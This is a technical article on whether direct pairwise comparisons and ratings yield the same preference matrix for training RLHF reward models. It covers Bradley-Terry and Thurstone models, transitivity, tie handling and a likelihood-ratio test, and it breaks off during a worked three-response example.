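# Do pairwise comparisons and ratings give the same human preference labels? Statistical tests and the effect of their modelling assumptions

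## Two ways of collecting preference labels and the models used to read them

Human preference labels record which items people judge to be better than others. Developers of language models collect them because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to define with rules, though most people can recognise them in an answer. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like a response, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

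Preference labels come in two formats. In a direct comparison, a person sees two responses together and says which is better. In a rating, a person scores one response. Ratings can be turned into comparisons by checking which of two separately rated responses has the higher score, which gives a ratings-derived comparison.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and a language model writes three responses, A, B and C. In direct comparisons, annotators prefer B to A, B to C, and A to C. Other annotators rate the responses from 1 to 7 and give A a 6, B a 5 and C a 5. The ratings therefore place A above B and C, which tie. The two sets of labels conflict on whether A or B is better, and the ratings show no preference between B and C. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of labels for the same responses, using 1-to-7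 ratings and independent pairwise choices.

A developer who has both sets can treat them as one if the two formats produce each answer with the same probability, so that the sets differ only by chance. A single conflict does not show that the formats differ, because people who answer the same question twice often answer differently, so two batches of direct comparisons would also conflict sometimes.

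### How each format trains a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. For comparisons, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard training loss. If annotators chose response $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss for that label is

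$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen response one point below. Training lowers the average loss over all labels, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones.

A model can be trained on ratings with plain regression. Bansal and colleagues rescale each 1-to-7 rating to a number between 0 and 1, pass the model's output through the same function $\sigma$, and penalise the squared difference between the two. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) also uses squared error, on helpfulness scores from a five-point scale. Its annotators rated both responses to a prompt and then stated a preference between them, so the same responses can be used to train a model on ratings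 or on preferences.

The logistic loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the loss unchanged, whereas the same shift would make all of a regression model's predictions wrong. The loss can't fix the absolute level of the scores because comparisons contain no information about it. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Ratings do contain information about the absolute level, and a test of whether the two formats agree has to leave it aside.

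One can also convert ratings into comparisons and train the reward model on them with the logistic loss. A simple method, which the RLHF textbook describes for the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The loss then does not depend on which format a label came from, so if the formats differ systematically, the reward model learns the difference as though it were part of what people want.

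### The preference matrix

Let $d$ be the number of items, here the responses, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that item $i$ wins a direct comparison with item $j$. The table of all these probabilities is the preference matrix $P$. For the three responses about the sky it might be

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4&0.7\\0.6&0.5&0.8\\0.3&0.2&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order A, B, C. The 0.4 in the first row means that A beats B in 40 percent of direct comparisons. A second matrix, $Q$, holds the same probabilities for ratings-derived comparisons. It might have 0.55 where $P$ has 0.4. Since $p_{ji}=1-p_{ij}$, each matrix contains $d(d-1)/2$ separate numbers, which is three for three items and 1,225 for fifty.

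This notation comes from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), the main theoretical treatment of the problem. The paper assumes that comparisons are independent and that there are no ties. Under these assumptions, if each pair receives $k$ labels from each format, the number of wins for $i$ over $j$ in each format follows a binomial distribution with $k$ trials and success probability $p_{ij}$ or $q_{ij}$.

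Even this simple description assumes that each pair has one fixed probability. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls this a common abstraction in RLHF, under which disagreement among raters is noise around a stable target. The paper contrasts it with the possibility that labels change with the rater's state.

Estimating $p_{ij}$ directly is often impractical because it requires many labels on the same pair, which reward-model datasets rarely have. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators typically compare a given response with another only once. A single label gives almost no information about a probability. The usual remedy is a model that links the pairs, so that a label on A against B also gives information about A against C.

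### The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models

Both models give each item $i$ a single score $w_i$ and make the preference probability a function of the difference between two scores:

$$p_{ij}=F(w_i-w_j).$$

The link function $F$ rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies $F(-t)=1-F(t)$, so the two items' chances of being preferred sum to 1. The model uses only differences between scores, so the data determine the scores only up to a common shift. Analysts usually remove this ambiguity by requiring the scores to sum to zero or by setting one score to zero.

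In the Bradley-Terry model $F$ is the logistic function:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_i-w_j)}}=\frac{e^{w_i}}{e^{w_i}+e^{w_j}}.$$

The second form is easier to compute with. If $e^{w_i}$ is the strength of item $i$, and A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability $4/6\approx 0.67$, B beats C with probability $2/3\approx 0.67$, and A beats C with probability $4/5=0.80$. The first two probabilities determine the third because odds multiply along a chain under Bradley-Terry, so odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C force odds of 4 to 1 for A over C. For $d$ items, this reduces the number of free parameters from $d(d-1)/2$ to $d-1$ (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). With fifty items, that is 49 numbers to estimate instead of 1,225.

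The logistic loss for reward models is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry formula, with $r(x,y)$ in place of $w_i$. Anyone who trains a reward model in the standard way therefore adopts Bradley-Terry's assumptions about how people choose, whether or not they mean to.

The Thurstone model replaces the logistic function with $\Phi$, the distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

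$$p_{ij}=\Phi(w_i-w_j).$$

Cattelan fits this model to the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities in pairs as places to spend a semester abroad. London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the model gives a probability of $\Phi(0.421)=0.66$ that a student prefers London to Paris. In the data, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided students evenly gives London 199 of 303, which is also 0.66.

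For moderate probabilities the two link functions are nearly interchangeable. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.667 each, Bradley-Terry puts A over C at 0.800 and Thurstone at 0.806, a gap that a few hundred labels could not reveal. Lopsided pairs separate them. With 0.9 in both steps, C still beats A 1.2 percent of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.5 percent under Thurstone. (The scores themselves are in different units. A difference of one point means 0.73 in the first model and 0.84 in the second.)

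### Both models as a score plus random noise

Both formulas follow from the same model of how people judge items. Suppose that each time a person judges item $i$, they perceive its quality as $w_i+e_i$, a fixed score plus a random error. They prefer $i$ to $j$ when $w_i+e_i>w_j+e_j$, or equivalently when $e_j-e_i<w_i-w_j$. The probability of this is the distribution function of $e_j-e_i$ at $w_i-w_j$. So $F$ is the distribution function of the difference between two errors, and choosing a link function means choosing a distribution for the noise.

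The Thurstone model assumes that the errors are independent and normal, so their difference is normal too. If the variance of the difference is set to 1, $F$ is $\Phi$.

For Bradley-Terry the errors must follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, whose distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Suppose that the perceived quality of $i$ comes out at $t$. Item $j$ falls below it with probability $\exp(-e^{w_j}e^{-t})$. Multiply this by the density of $i$'s perceived quality, $e^{w_i}e^{-t}\exp(-e^{w_i}e^{-t})$, and integrate over all $t$. With the substitution $s=e^{-t}$,

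$$p_{ij}=\int_0^\infty e^{w_i}\exp\!\big(-(e^{w_i}+e^{w_j})\,s\big)\,ds=\frac{e^{w_i}}{e^{w_i}+e^{w_j}}.$$

The noise can be interpreted in two ways. Sun and colleagues assume that each annotator has fixed biases and would always answer the same way, so the randomness comes from the developer's draw of one person from the crowd. They add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison is random. The two interpretations are equivalent for single labels from separate people, but they lead to different predictions when one annotator labels many pairs.

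Ratings fit the same story. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write a rating of item $i$ as $w_i$ plus normal noise, next to a Thurstone comparison built from the same scores. Now let the noise in a rating have standard deviation $\sigma_c$ and the noise in a direct comparison $\sigma_o$. The difference between two independent ratings has noise of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, so before anyone rounds to whole points, item $i$ gets the higher rating with probability

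$$q_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i-w_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c}\right), \qquad\text{while}\qquad p_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i-w_j}{\sigma_o}\right).$$

The matrices agree only if $\sigma_o=\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, and there is no particular reason to expect people's errors to satisfy that equation. If differences between ratings were twice as noisy as direct comparisons, the 0.66 for London over Paris would drop to 0.58. Two formats can thus reflect the same opinions about every item and rank the items the same way on average, but still have different preference matrices.

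### Weaker assumptions: stochastic transitivity

A single score per item may be too much to assume. Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions that keep the idea of one ordering of the items but drop the exact formula. Take any three items with $p_{ij}\ge 1/2$ and $p_{jk}\ge 1/2$, so that $i$ is at least level with $j$, and $j$ with $k$. The conditions differ in what they require of $i$ against $k$:

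- Strong: $p_{ik}\ge\max\{p_{ij},p_{jk}\}$.
- Moderate: $p_{ik}\ge\min\{p_{ij},p_{jk}\}$.
- Weak: $p_{ik}\ge 1/2$.

Definitions vary slightly. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), for instance, defines the moderate case as requiring $p_{ik}$ to exceed the minimum unless all three probabilities are equal. The table gives a three-item example for each level.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Most restrictive assumption that holds |
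|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Bradley-Terry |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Strong transitivity |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Moderate transitivity |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Weak transitivity |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | None |

In the second row, Bradley-Terry would need 0.84 for A over C and Thurstone 0.85, so both fail although the ordering is perfectly regular.

We should expect real text to follow the pattern in the third row. Suppose B is a copy of A with one sentence garbled, and C is an answer in a quite different style. Nearly everyone prefers A to B, because the flaw is obvious and nothing else differs. People's tastes differ over C, so A beats it only 70 percent of the time and B only 60 percent. This cannot happen if the answers differ only by their positions on a single scale. *Is Complexity the Problem?* explains that strong transitivity would then hold, because the distance from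 A to C is at least as great as the distance from A to B or from B to C. Here, nearly everyone prefers A to B because the two are easy to compare, and giving each answer a single score cannot capture how easy a particular pair is to compare.

The fourth row preserves the ordering but little else. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), a paper on eliciting comparisons from people, constructs a model of this sort in which the larger of the two intermediate probabilities is 0.9 and the outer one is 0.6. The last row is a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce it.

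The classes nest, each inside the next:

$$\{\text{Bradley-Terry, Thurstone}\}\subset\text{score-based}\subset\text{strong}\subset\text{moderate}\subset\text{weak}\subset\text{no model}.$$

"Score-based" covers every model of the form $F(w_i-w_j)$ with a valid link function. Such models are strongly transitive because the sum of two non-negative differences is at least as large as either difference. Strong transitivity implies moderate because a maximum is never below a minimum, and moderate implies weak because both probabilities in the minimum are at least one half. With three items, some link function will fit any strongly transitive example, including the second row of the table. With four items, this can fail. Rank the items A, B, C, D, and let $p_{AB}=0.6$, $p_{BC}=0.6$, $p_{CD}=0.7$, $p_{AC}=0.8$, $p_{BD}=0.75$ and $p_{AD}=0.9$. These probabilities are strongly transitive, but no scores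 fit them. If scores existed, C and D would be further apart than A and B, because $p_{CD}$ is larger than $p_{AB}$. Adding the distance from B to C to both sides would put B and D further apart than A and C. Then $p_{BD}$ would have to be at least as large as $p_{AC}$, but it is smaller.

The choice of transitivity assumption affects what can be estimated from the data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proved that under strong transitivity the error in estimating a preference matrix shrinks as the number of items grows, while moderate and weak transitivity do not permit meaningful estimation. Testing whether two matrices are equal is a different task from estimating either one, and it can work where estimation fails.

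### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the formats agree, $P=Q$. A Type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, which here means concluding that the formats differ when they agree. The analyst sets a maximum probability for this error in advance, commonly 5 percent. A Type II error is failing to reject the null hypothesis when the formats differ, and the power of a test is one minus the probability of that error. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as far from it as the data observed. Cattelan tests whether the Vienna students rate St. Gallen above Milan. The scores differ by 0.085 with a standard error of 0.043, a ratio of 1.98. If the two universities were level, a ratio at least that high would occur about 2 percent of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02 and a test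 at the 5 percent level rejects equality.

A significance test limits how often we wrongly find a difference between the two formats, but not how often we miss a real one. Reports of "no significant difference" often overlook this. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 in direct comparisons and 0.6 in those derived from ratings, and each format supplies 50 labels on this pair. A standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level will detect the difference less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly 350 labels from each format. A non-significant result from 50 labels is therefore almost no evidence that the formats agree. Positive evidence for a property requires a test whose null hypothesis is that the property is absent. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) takes the failure of weak transitivity as its null hypothesis, so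 rejecting it supports a consistent ordering.

### Why the formats might differ

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) finds that direct comparisons are less error-prone than comparisons derived from ratings, and argues that people may not compare two things by first scoring each one. If they did, the paper reasons, asking for ratings and ordering them afterwards should be just as accurate. This inference is plausible but not conclusive, because a person who sees two responses side by side might still score both, only more carefully, since each response exposes the faults of the other. $P$ and $Q$ would differ under either explanation, so a test of $P=Q$ cannot distinguish them.

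Raters also use the range of scores differently, so an average rating mixes the quality of an item with the habits of whoever rated it (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 2026). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. A scale with few points also hides small preferences. Wang and colleagues remark that two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even if one is better.

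When annotators use the rating scale differently, the effect on comparisons derived from their ratings depends on whether the same annotator rated both responses. Suppose a strict annotator gives response A a 4 and a lenient one gives response B a 6, but both would choose A if they saw the two together. Comparing the ratings would label B as preferred. If either annotator had rated both responses, their strictness or leniency would have cancelled when one rating was subtracted from the other, and A would have been preferred.

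## Converting ratings to comparisons and stating what "the same distribution" means

To convert ratings to comparisons, the analyst first chooses whose ratings to compare, because an annotator's strictness cancels only when both scores come from that annotator. The analyst then decides which pairs to form and how to treat equal ratings. Each decision changes $Q$, and can create or hide a difference from $P$ that has nothing to do with how people judge the items.

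### Whose ratings to compare

Comparing scores from the same rater removes the effects of strictness and of other differences in how raters use the scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) models each rater's score as an increasing function of the item's true value. One rater may use only the top of the scale and another may exaggerate small differences, but each still gives the better item the higher score. This ordering is guaranteed only when the scores have no noise or rounding.

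Scores from different raters have no such protection. Wang and Shah imagine an extreme case in which one rater never scores below 0.6 and the other never scores above 0.4, so the lenient rater's item always wins. If the raters are assigned to items at random, the label is equally likely to favour either item.

Real raters' scores overlap more than this, so the distortion is usually smaller. Suppose two items are 1.5 points apart and each rating has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A single rater scores the better item higher with probability $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt2)=0.86$. If raters also differ in leniency, again with a standard deviation of 1, and a different rater scores each item, the probability falls to $\Phi(1.5/2)=0.77$. One person judges both items in a direct comparison, so the same-rater probability is the fair one to compare it with.

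If each person saw only one response, the ratings being compared must come from different raters. Using different raters also avoids the problem that someone who scores both responses may not score them separately. Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both responses together, so their ratings may already contain a comparison. Agreement between the formats in that data is therefore weak evidence about ratings collected one at a time.

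Averaging several raters' scores before comparing items is a poor option for this purpose. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) gives an example in which three assessors rate item A 3, 2 and 3, and item B 3, 3 and 4. Both averages round to 3, a tie, but comparing assessor by assessor gives one tie and two wins for B. Without rounding, an average of three ratings is still less noisy than one person's judgement, so a $Q$ built from averages would be more decisive than a $P$ built from single choices, even if everyone held the same opinions in both formats.

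### Which pairs to form

A person who rates ten items supplies 45 pairs, or five if the analyst uses each rating only once. Rastogi and colleagues describe both schemes for data in which people rank several items, and call the first complete and the second disjoint. The complete scheme uses every pair, but its comparisons share errors. If a rater happens to overrate item A, A wins too often against all nine others. When the rating errors are independent and equally large, two score differences that share an item have a correlation of one half. The 45 labels therefore contain much less information than 45 independent ones, and a test that treats them as independent can reject the null hypothesis too often.

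Disjoint pairs remove this overlap, although a rater's labels may still be related in other ways. The crowdsourcing data that Rastogi and colleagues tested fit the disjoint scheme, since 39 workers' ratings of ten taglines gave 195 labels, or five per worker. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) instead uses all pairs of films rated by the same user in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. It uses these pairs only to measure how often rating gaps of each size occur, and the overlap matters much less for that.

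The analyst should fix the pairs before looking at the scores, because re-pairing items to avoid ties would favour pairs with obvious gaps. The direct comparisons should also cover these pairs. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) describes a study that converted each person's category ratings into pairwise preferences, then collected direct comparisons only for pairs that the ratings had left ambiguous. This design needs fewer comparisons to build a quality scale, but it can't be used to test whether the formats agree, because people didn't directly compare the pairs that the ratings had separated.

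### What to do with equal ratings

Ties are unavoidable when there are many items and few scores. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5. An expert who gave each score to ten paintings would still tie 225 of the 1,225 pairs, and any less even use of the scale would produce more ties.

One can keep ties as a third outcome. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) argues for this in machine translation, where experts score translations by counting errors. In the English–German data, 40 percent of all pairs tied because neither translation contained an error, and such a tie is a finding about the translations. Keeping ties makes sense for a comparison of formats only if the people making direct comparisons could also answer "equal". Zhao and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues offered that answer. Wang and colleagues deliberately did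 not, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice.

Dropping ties is the most common choice, mainly because the standard models and tests require a winner. *PEAR* (2026), a paper on scoring translations in pairs, removed every pair with tied human scores to compare its system with one that cannot predict ties. Bansal and colleagues removed "equal" labels before training a reward model on comparisons, arguing that the model can't learn from them.

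The third option is to split ties, either by a coin toss or by counting half a win for each item. Both methods give the same expected result, but coin tosses add noise, while half wins violate the binomial assumption of some tests. Shah and colleagues counted a tie as half an error when they measured the accuracy of ratings-derived comparisons. *IRPM* (2026) does the equivalent for a reward model that scores each response on a bounded scale. Splitting also lets a reward model learn from ties. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), Nakano and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the two possible winners, which gives a loss that is lowest when the two scores are equal.

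If the direct comparisons forced a choice, splitting ties is the natural way to match them. This assumes that a rater who gave two equal scores would have chosen at random if forced, which is often wrong. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

The choice between these rules can greatly change the measured disagreement. Bansal and colleagues tabulate 500 human comparisons by what the ratings implied and what people chose directly. If ties count as a third outcome, the formats disagree on 59 percent of the comparisons. The figure falls to 43 percent if ties in both formats are split, and to 34 percent if every pair that tied in either format is dropped. Chance accounts for some of the disagreement in all three figures, but they all come from the same people's answers.

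### Four null hypotheses

"The formats agree" can mean at least four things. For a pair $i,j$, let $p^+_{ij}$, $p^0_{ij}$ and $p^-_{ij}$ be the probabilities that a direct comparison favours $i$, ends in a tie, or favours $j$. Let $q^+_{ij}$, $q^0_{ij}$ and $q^-_{ij}$ be the corresponding probabilities for comparisons derived from ratings.

| Null hypothesis | Condition, for every pair | What may still differ |
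|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | $p^+_{ij}=q^+_{ij}$, $p^0_{ij}=q^0_{ij}$ and $p^-_{ij}=q^-_{ij}$ | Nothing |
| Equal decisive labels | $\dfrac{p^+_{ij}}{p^+_{ij}+p^-_{ij}}=\dfrac{q^+_{ij}}{q^+_{ij}+q^-_{ij}}$ | How often people see a tie |
| Equal scores up to scale | $p_{ij}=F(w_i-w_j)$ and $q_{ij}=F\big(c\,(w_i-w_j)\big)$, with one $c>0$ for all pairs | How noisy each format is |
| Equal ordering | $p^+_{ij}>p^-_{ij}$ exactly when $q^+_{ij}>q^-_{ij}$ | How strong each preference is |

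Equal outcomes imply equal decisive labels, which imply equal ordering. Equal scores up to scale also imply equal ordering, but this condition depends on a model as well as on the formats. If both formats contained the same preference cycle, their outcomes could match perfectly even though no set of scores would fit either one.

The test of $P=Q$ by Rastogi and colleagues assumes that there are no ties, so the hypothesis it tests depends on how the analyst removed them. If ties were dropped, it tests whether the decisive labels have the same distribution in both formats. If each tie was split equally between the two items, it tests whether $p^+_{ij}+\tfrac12p^0_{ij}$ equals $q^+_{ij}+\tfrac12q^0_{ij}$. Suppose 70 percent of decisive labels favour A in both formats, but direct comparisons never tie and ratings tie 40 percent of the time. Dropping ties gives 0.70 in both formats, while splitting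 them gives 0.70 for the direct comparisons and 0.62 for the ratings.

Research on image quality commonly assumes that ratings and comparisons reflect the same scores up to scale. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) places both on one quality scale using a linear formula. The formula has separate parameters for each dataset because rating scales and the variation within and between observers differ. The test of this assumption leaves $c$ free and checks whether a single set of scores fits both formats.

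Equal ordering is weaker still. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) models people who agree completely on the order of the items but rate each one only 0 or 1. Each person has their own threshold and gives two items different ratings only if the threshold falls between them. Both formats reflect the same order, but a single comparison would reveal the order of any pair, whereas one person's ratings leave most pairs tied.

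### A worked example

Let items A, B and C have scores of 4, 3.5 and 2.5. A rater perceives each score with an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, and reports the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. People who compare two items directly work from the same scores and must pick a winner. The error in their perceived difference has a standard deviation of 1, compared with $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for the difference between two of a rater's perceived scores before rounding.

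The direct comparisons follow the Thurstone model, so A beats B with probability $\Phi(4-3.5)=0.69$. For the ratings, we first need the probability of each possible rating. *Notes on the Bayesian cumulative probit* (Kurz, 2021) gives this as the distribution function at the category's upper threshold minus its value at the lower one. For example, A gets a 4 with probability $\Phi(4.5-4)-\Phi(3.5-4)=0.383$.

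| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.242 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| B | 0.023 | 0.136 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.159 |
| C | 0.159 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.136 | 0.023 |

A gets the higher rating if it scores 2 and B scores 1, if it scores 3 and B scores 1 or 2, and so on:

$$q^+_{AB}=0.061(0.023)+0.242(0.159)+0.383(0.500)+0.309(0.841)=0.49.$$

The probability of a tie is the sum of the products down each column, which is 0.27. The other pairs work the same way.

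| Pair | Direct comparison | Ratings before rounding | Rounded: higher / equal / lower | Ties dropped | Ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| B over C | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| A over C | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The direct-comparison column contains the three free entries of $P$, and each of the last two columns contains the corresponding entries of a possible $Q$. Both versions of $Q$ differ from $P$, even though everyone in the example agrees on what the items are worth.

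Noise accounts for the difference between the direct comparisons and the unrounded ratings, and rounding accounts for the rest. To see the effect of rounding alone, suppose direct comparisons were as noisy as differences between ratings. $P$ would then equal the column of unrounded ratings. Dropping ties would make the ratings-derived labels look more decisive than the direct ones, at 0.81 against 0.76 for B over C, and splitting ties would make them look less decisive, at 0.74. These gaps are small, and detecting the one between 0.81 and 0.76 with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level takes roughly 1,100 decisive labels from each format on that pair. A test that combines many pairs needs fewer labels on each, and could well reject equality only because the ratings are rounded.

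### What dropping ties selects

Dropping ties makes the ratings look more decisive because it discards the close comparisons. Rounding never reverses an order, so we can work out which item in each tied pair was ahead before rounding. A was ahead of B in 54 percent of the ties, compared with 67 percent of the labels that did not tie. The figures are 58 and 81 percent for B over C, and 62 and 90 percent for A over C. Because the better item was ahead in more than half of the ties, splitting them evenly makes the ratings look slightly less decisive than they are.

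Dropping also changes the mix of pairs. It removes 27 percent of the labels on A and B, the closest pair, but only 16 percent of those on A and C. A dataset that began with equal numbers of labels on every pair ends up with more on the pairs that are easier to tell apart.

Deutsch and colleagues show how much this can distort a result. They sorted an automatic metric's scores for translations into a few equal-width buckets, which can only lose information, but the metric's measured correlation with human scores rose by a large margin. The correlation was undefined for any sentence whose translations all landed in one bucket, so the average left out those sentences, which tended to be the hard ones.

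Some datasets also require a minimum gap between the two ratings. The organisers of a yearly machine-translation competition derived comparisons from ratings on a 100-point scale and discarded every pair less than 25 points apart. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) reports that a ranking model trained on these labels did unexpectedly poorly at comparing whole translation systems. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to separate the clear cases while struggling with the others. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is what one would expect when the training labels exclude close pairs.

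### Different probabilities, same ordering

The example violates equal outcomes because 16 to 27 percent of the labels converted from ratings are ties, while none of the direct comparisons are. It also violates equal decisive labels, by two to three percentage points per pair.

The hypothesis of equal scores up to scale holds exactly before rounding, with $c=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. To check it after rounding, we can apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to each entry of $Q$ and divide by the difference in scores, which should give the same $c$ for every pair. If we split ties, the results are 0.64, 0.65 and 0.65, so rounding has almost exactly the same effect as adding a little noise. If we drop ties, the results fall from 0.90 for the closest pair to 0.86 for the furthest. Splitting ties is therefore better for testing this hypothesis, at least for items like these.

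Equal ordering holds under every rule, because A is ahead of B, and B ahead of C, in each column of probabilities. This relies on all three items having equally noisy ratings. If the noise differs, the ceiling of the rating scale can reverse the order of a divisive response and a safe one. Suppose item D has a score of 4.6 but divides opinion, so that its ratings have a standard deviation of 2 before rounding, while item E has a score of 4.5 and hardly varies. E then gets a 4 or a 5 with equal probability, while D can't go above 5 but can fall far below 4. D gets the higher rating 26 percent of the time and the lower one 39 percent of the time, although direct comparisons based on the same perceptions would favour D slightly.

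$P$ and $Q$ can differ without a reversal like this. For A, B and C, a test of equal outcomes is certain to reject with enough labels, even though both formats rank the items identically.

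## Testing for a difference under Bradley-Terry or Thurstone

If both formats follow the Bradley-Terry model, $P=Q$ holds exactly when the two formats have the same score differences. The null hypothesis then has $d-1$ equations instead of $d(d-1)/2$. The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the model fits the labels when each format has its own scores, and checks whether chance could explain the improvement.

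### The likelihood-ratio test

Suppose item $i$ beat item $j$ in $x_{ij}$ of $n_{ij}$ labels. The log-likelihood of a set of scores $w$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed labels. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$\ell(w)=\sum_{i<j}\Big[x_{ij}\log F(w_i-w_j)+(n_{ij}-x_{ij})\log F(w_j-w_i)\Big].$$

The test has four steps:

1. Pool the labels from both formats and find the single set of scores that maximises $\ell$. Call the maximum $\ell_0$.
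2. Fit the direct comparisons alone and the ratings-derived comparisons alone. Call these maxima $\ell_P$ and $\ell_Q$.
3. Compute $\Lambda=2(\ell_P+\ell_Q-\ell_0)$. This is never negative, because the separate fits could always reuse the pooled scores.
4. Compare $\Lambda$ with a chi-square distribution on $d-1$ degrees of freedom, and reject $P=Q$ if it exceeds the chosen upper percentage point.

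A chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of the squares of $m$ independent standard normal variables. Here $m$ is the number of extra parameters in the separate fits. The separate fits have $2(d-1)$ free scores in total and the pooled fit has $d-1$, so $m = d-1$.

Standard software can do all of this, because Bradley-Terry is a form of logistic regression, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) explains. Each label becomes a row with $+1$ in the column for item $i$, $-1$ in the column for item $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The analyst omits the intercept and one item's column. Adding a second copy of the columns, multiplied by an indicator for the ratings-derived rows, gives each format its own scores. Regression software reports the deviance of each fit, and $\Lambda$ is the drop in deviance from adding the second copy.

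The test dates from the early work on the model. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes a small example that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times. Judge 1 preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and judge 2 preferred it in seven. Recomputing the statistic from the win counts gives $\Lambda=8.50$ on 2 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.014, so the judges appear to have had different tastes. Pooling their labels hides this, because the combined wins were 8, 12 and 10 out of 20, and a test on those totals finds no difference between the diets.

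Bradley describes the same test for groups of people and for different evaluation conditions, which would include different formats. The test has $(g-1)(d-1)$ degrees of freedom for $g$ groups. The R package eba has a function for it, which R Documentation's *Group Effects in Elimination-by-Aspects (EBA) Models* demonstrates on the pork data. For complete rankings, Hollander and Sethuraman argued in *Testing for Agreement Between Two Groups of Judges* that an existing test of agreement was misleading, and adapted a procedure of Wald and Wolfowitz to replace it.

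### Three responses with 100 labels per pair

Suppose that each format supplies 100 decisive labels on every pair of responses A, B and C.

| Pair | Wins in direct comparisons | Wins in ratings-derived comparisons | Pooled wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 130 of 200 |
| B over C | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 130 of 200 |
| A over C | 84 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 153 of 200 |

We can fit Bradley-Terry to these counts almost by hand. Bradley notes that each item's total number of wins contains all the information about the scores, and the best-fitting scores are those that make the expected totals equal the observed ones. In the direct comparisons, A has 154 wins, B has 100 and C has 46. A is as far above 100 as C is below it, so B's score lies halfway between the other two. Only the gap $g$ between neighbouring scores remains to be found, and A's wins determine it:

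$$100\,\sigma(g)+100\,\sigma(2g)=154,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=0.837.$$

A wins 129 of the ratings-derived labels, and solving the same equation with 129 on the right-hand side gives $g=0.402$. A wins 283 of the 400 pooled labels.

| | Pooled labels | Direct only | Ratings-derived only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbouring scores | 0.601 | 0.837 | 0.402 |
| Fitted probability, A over B | 0.646 | 0.698 | 0.599 |
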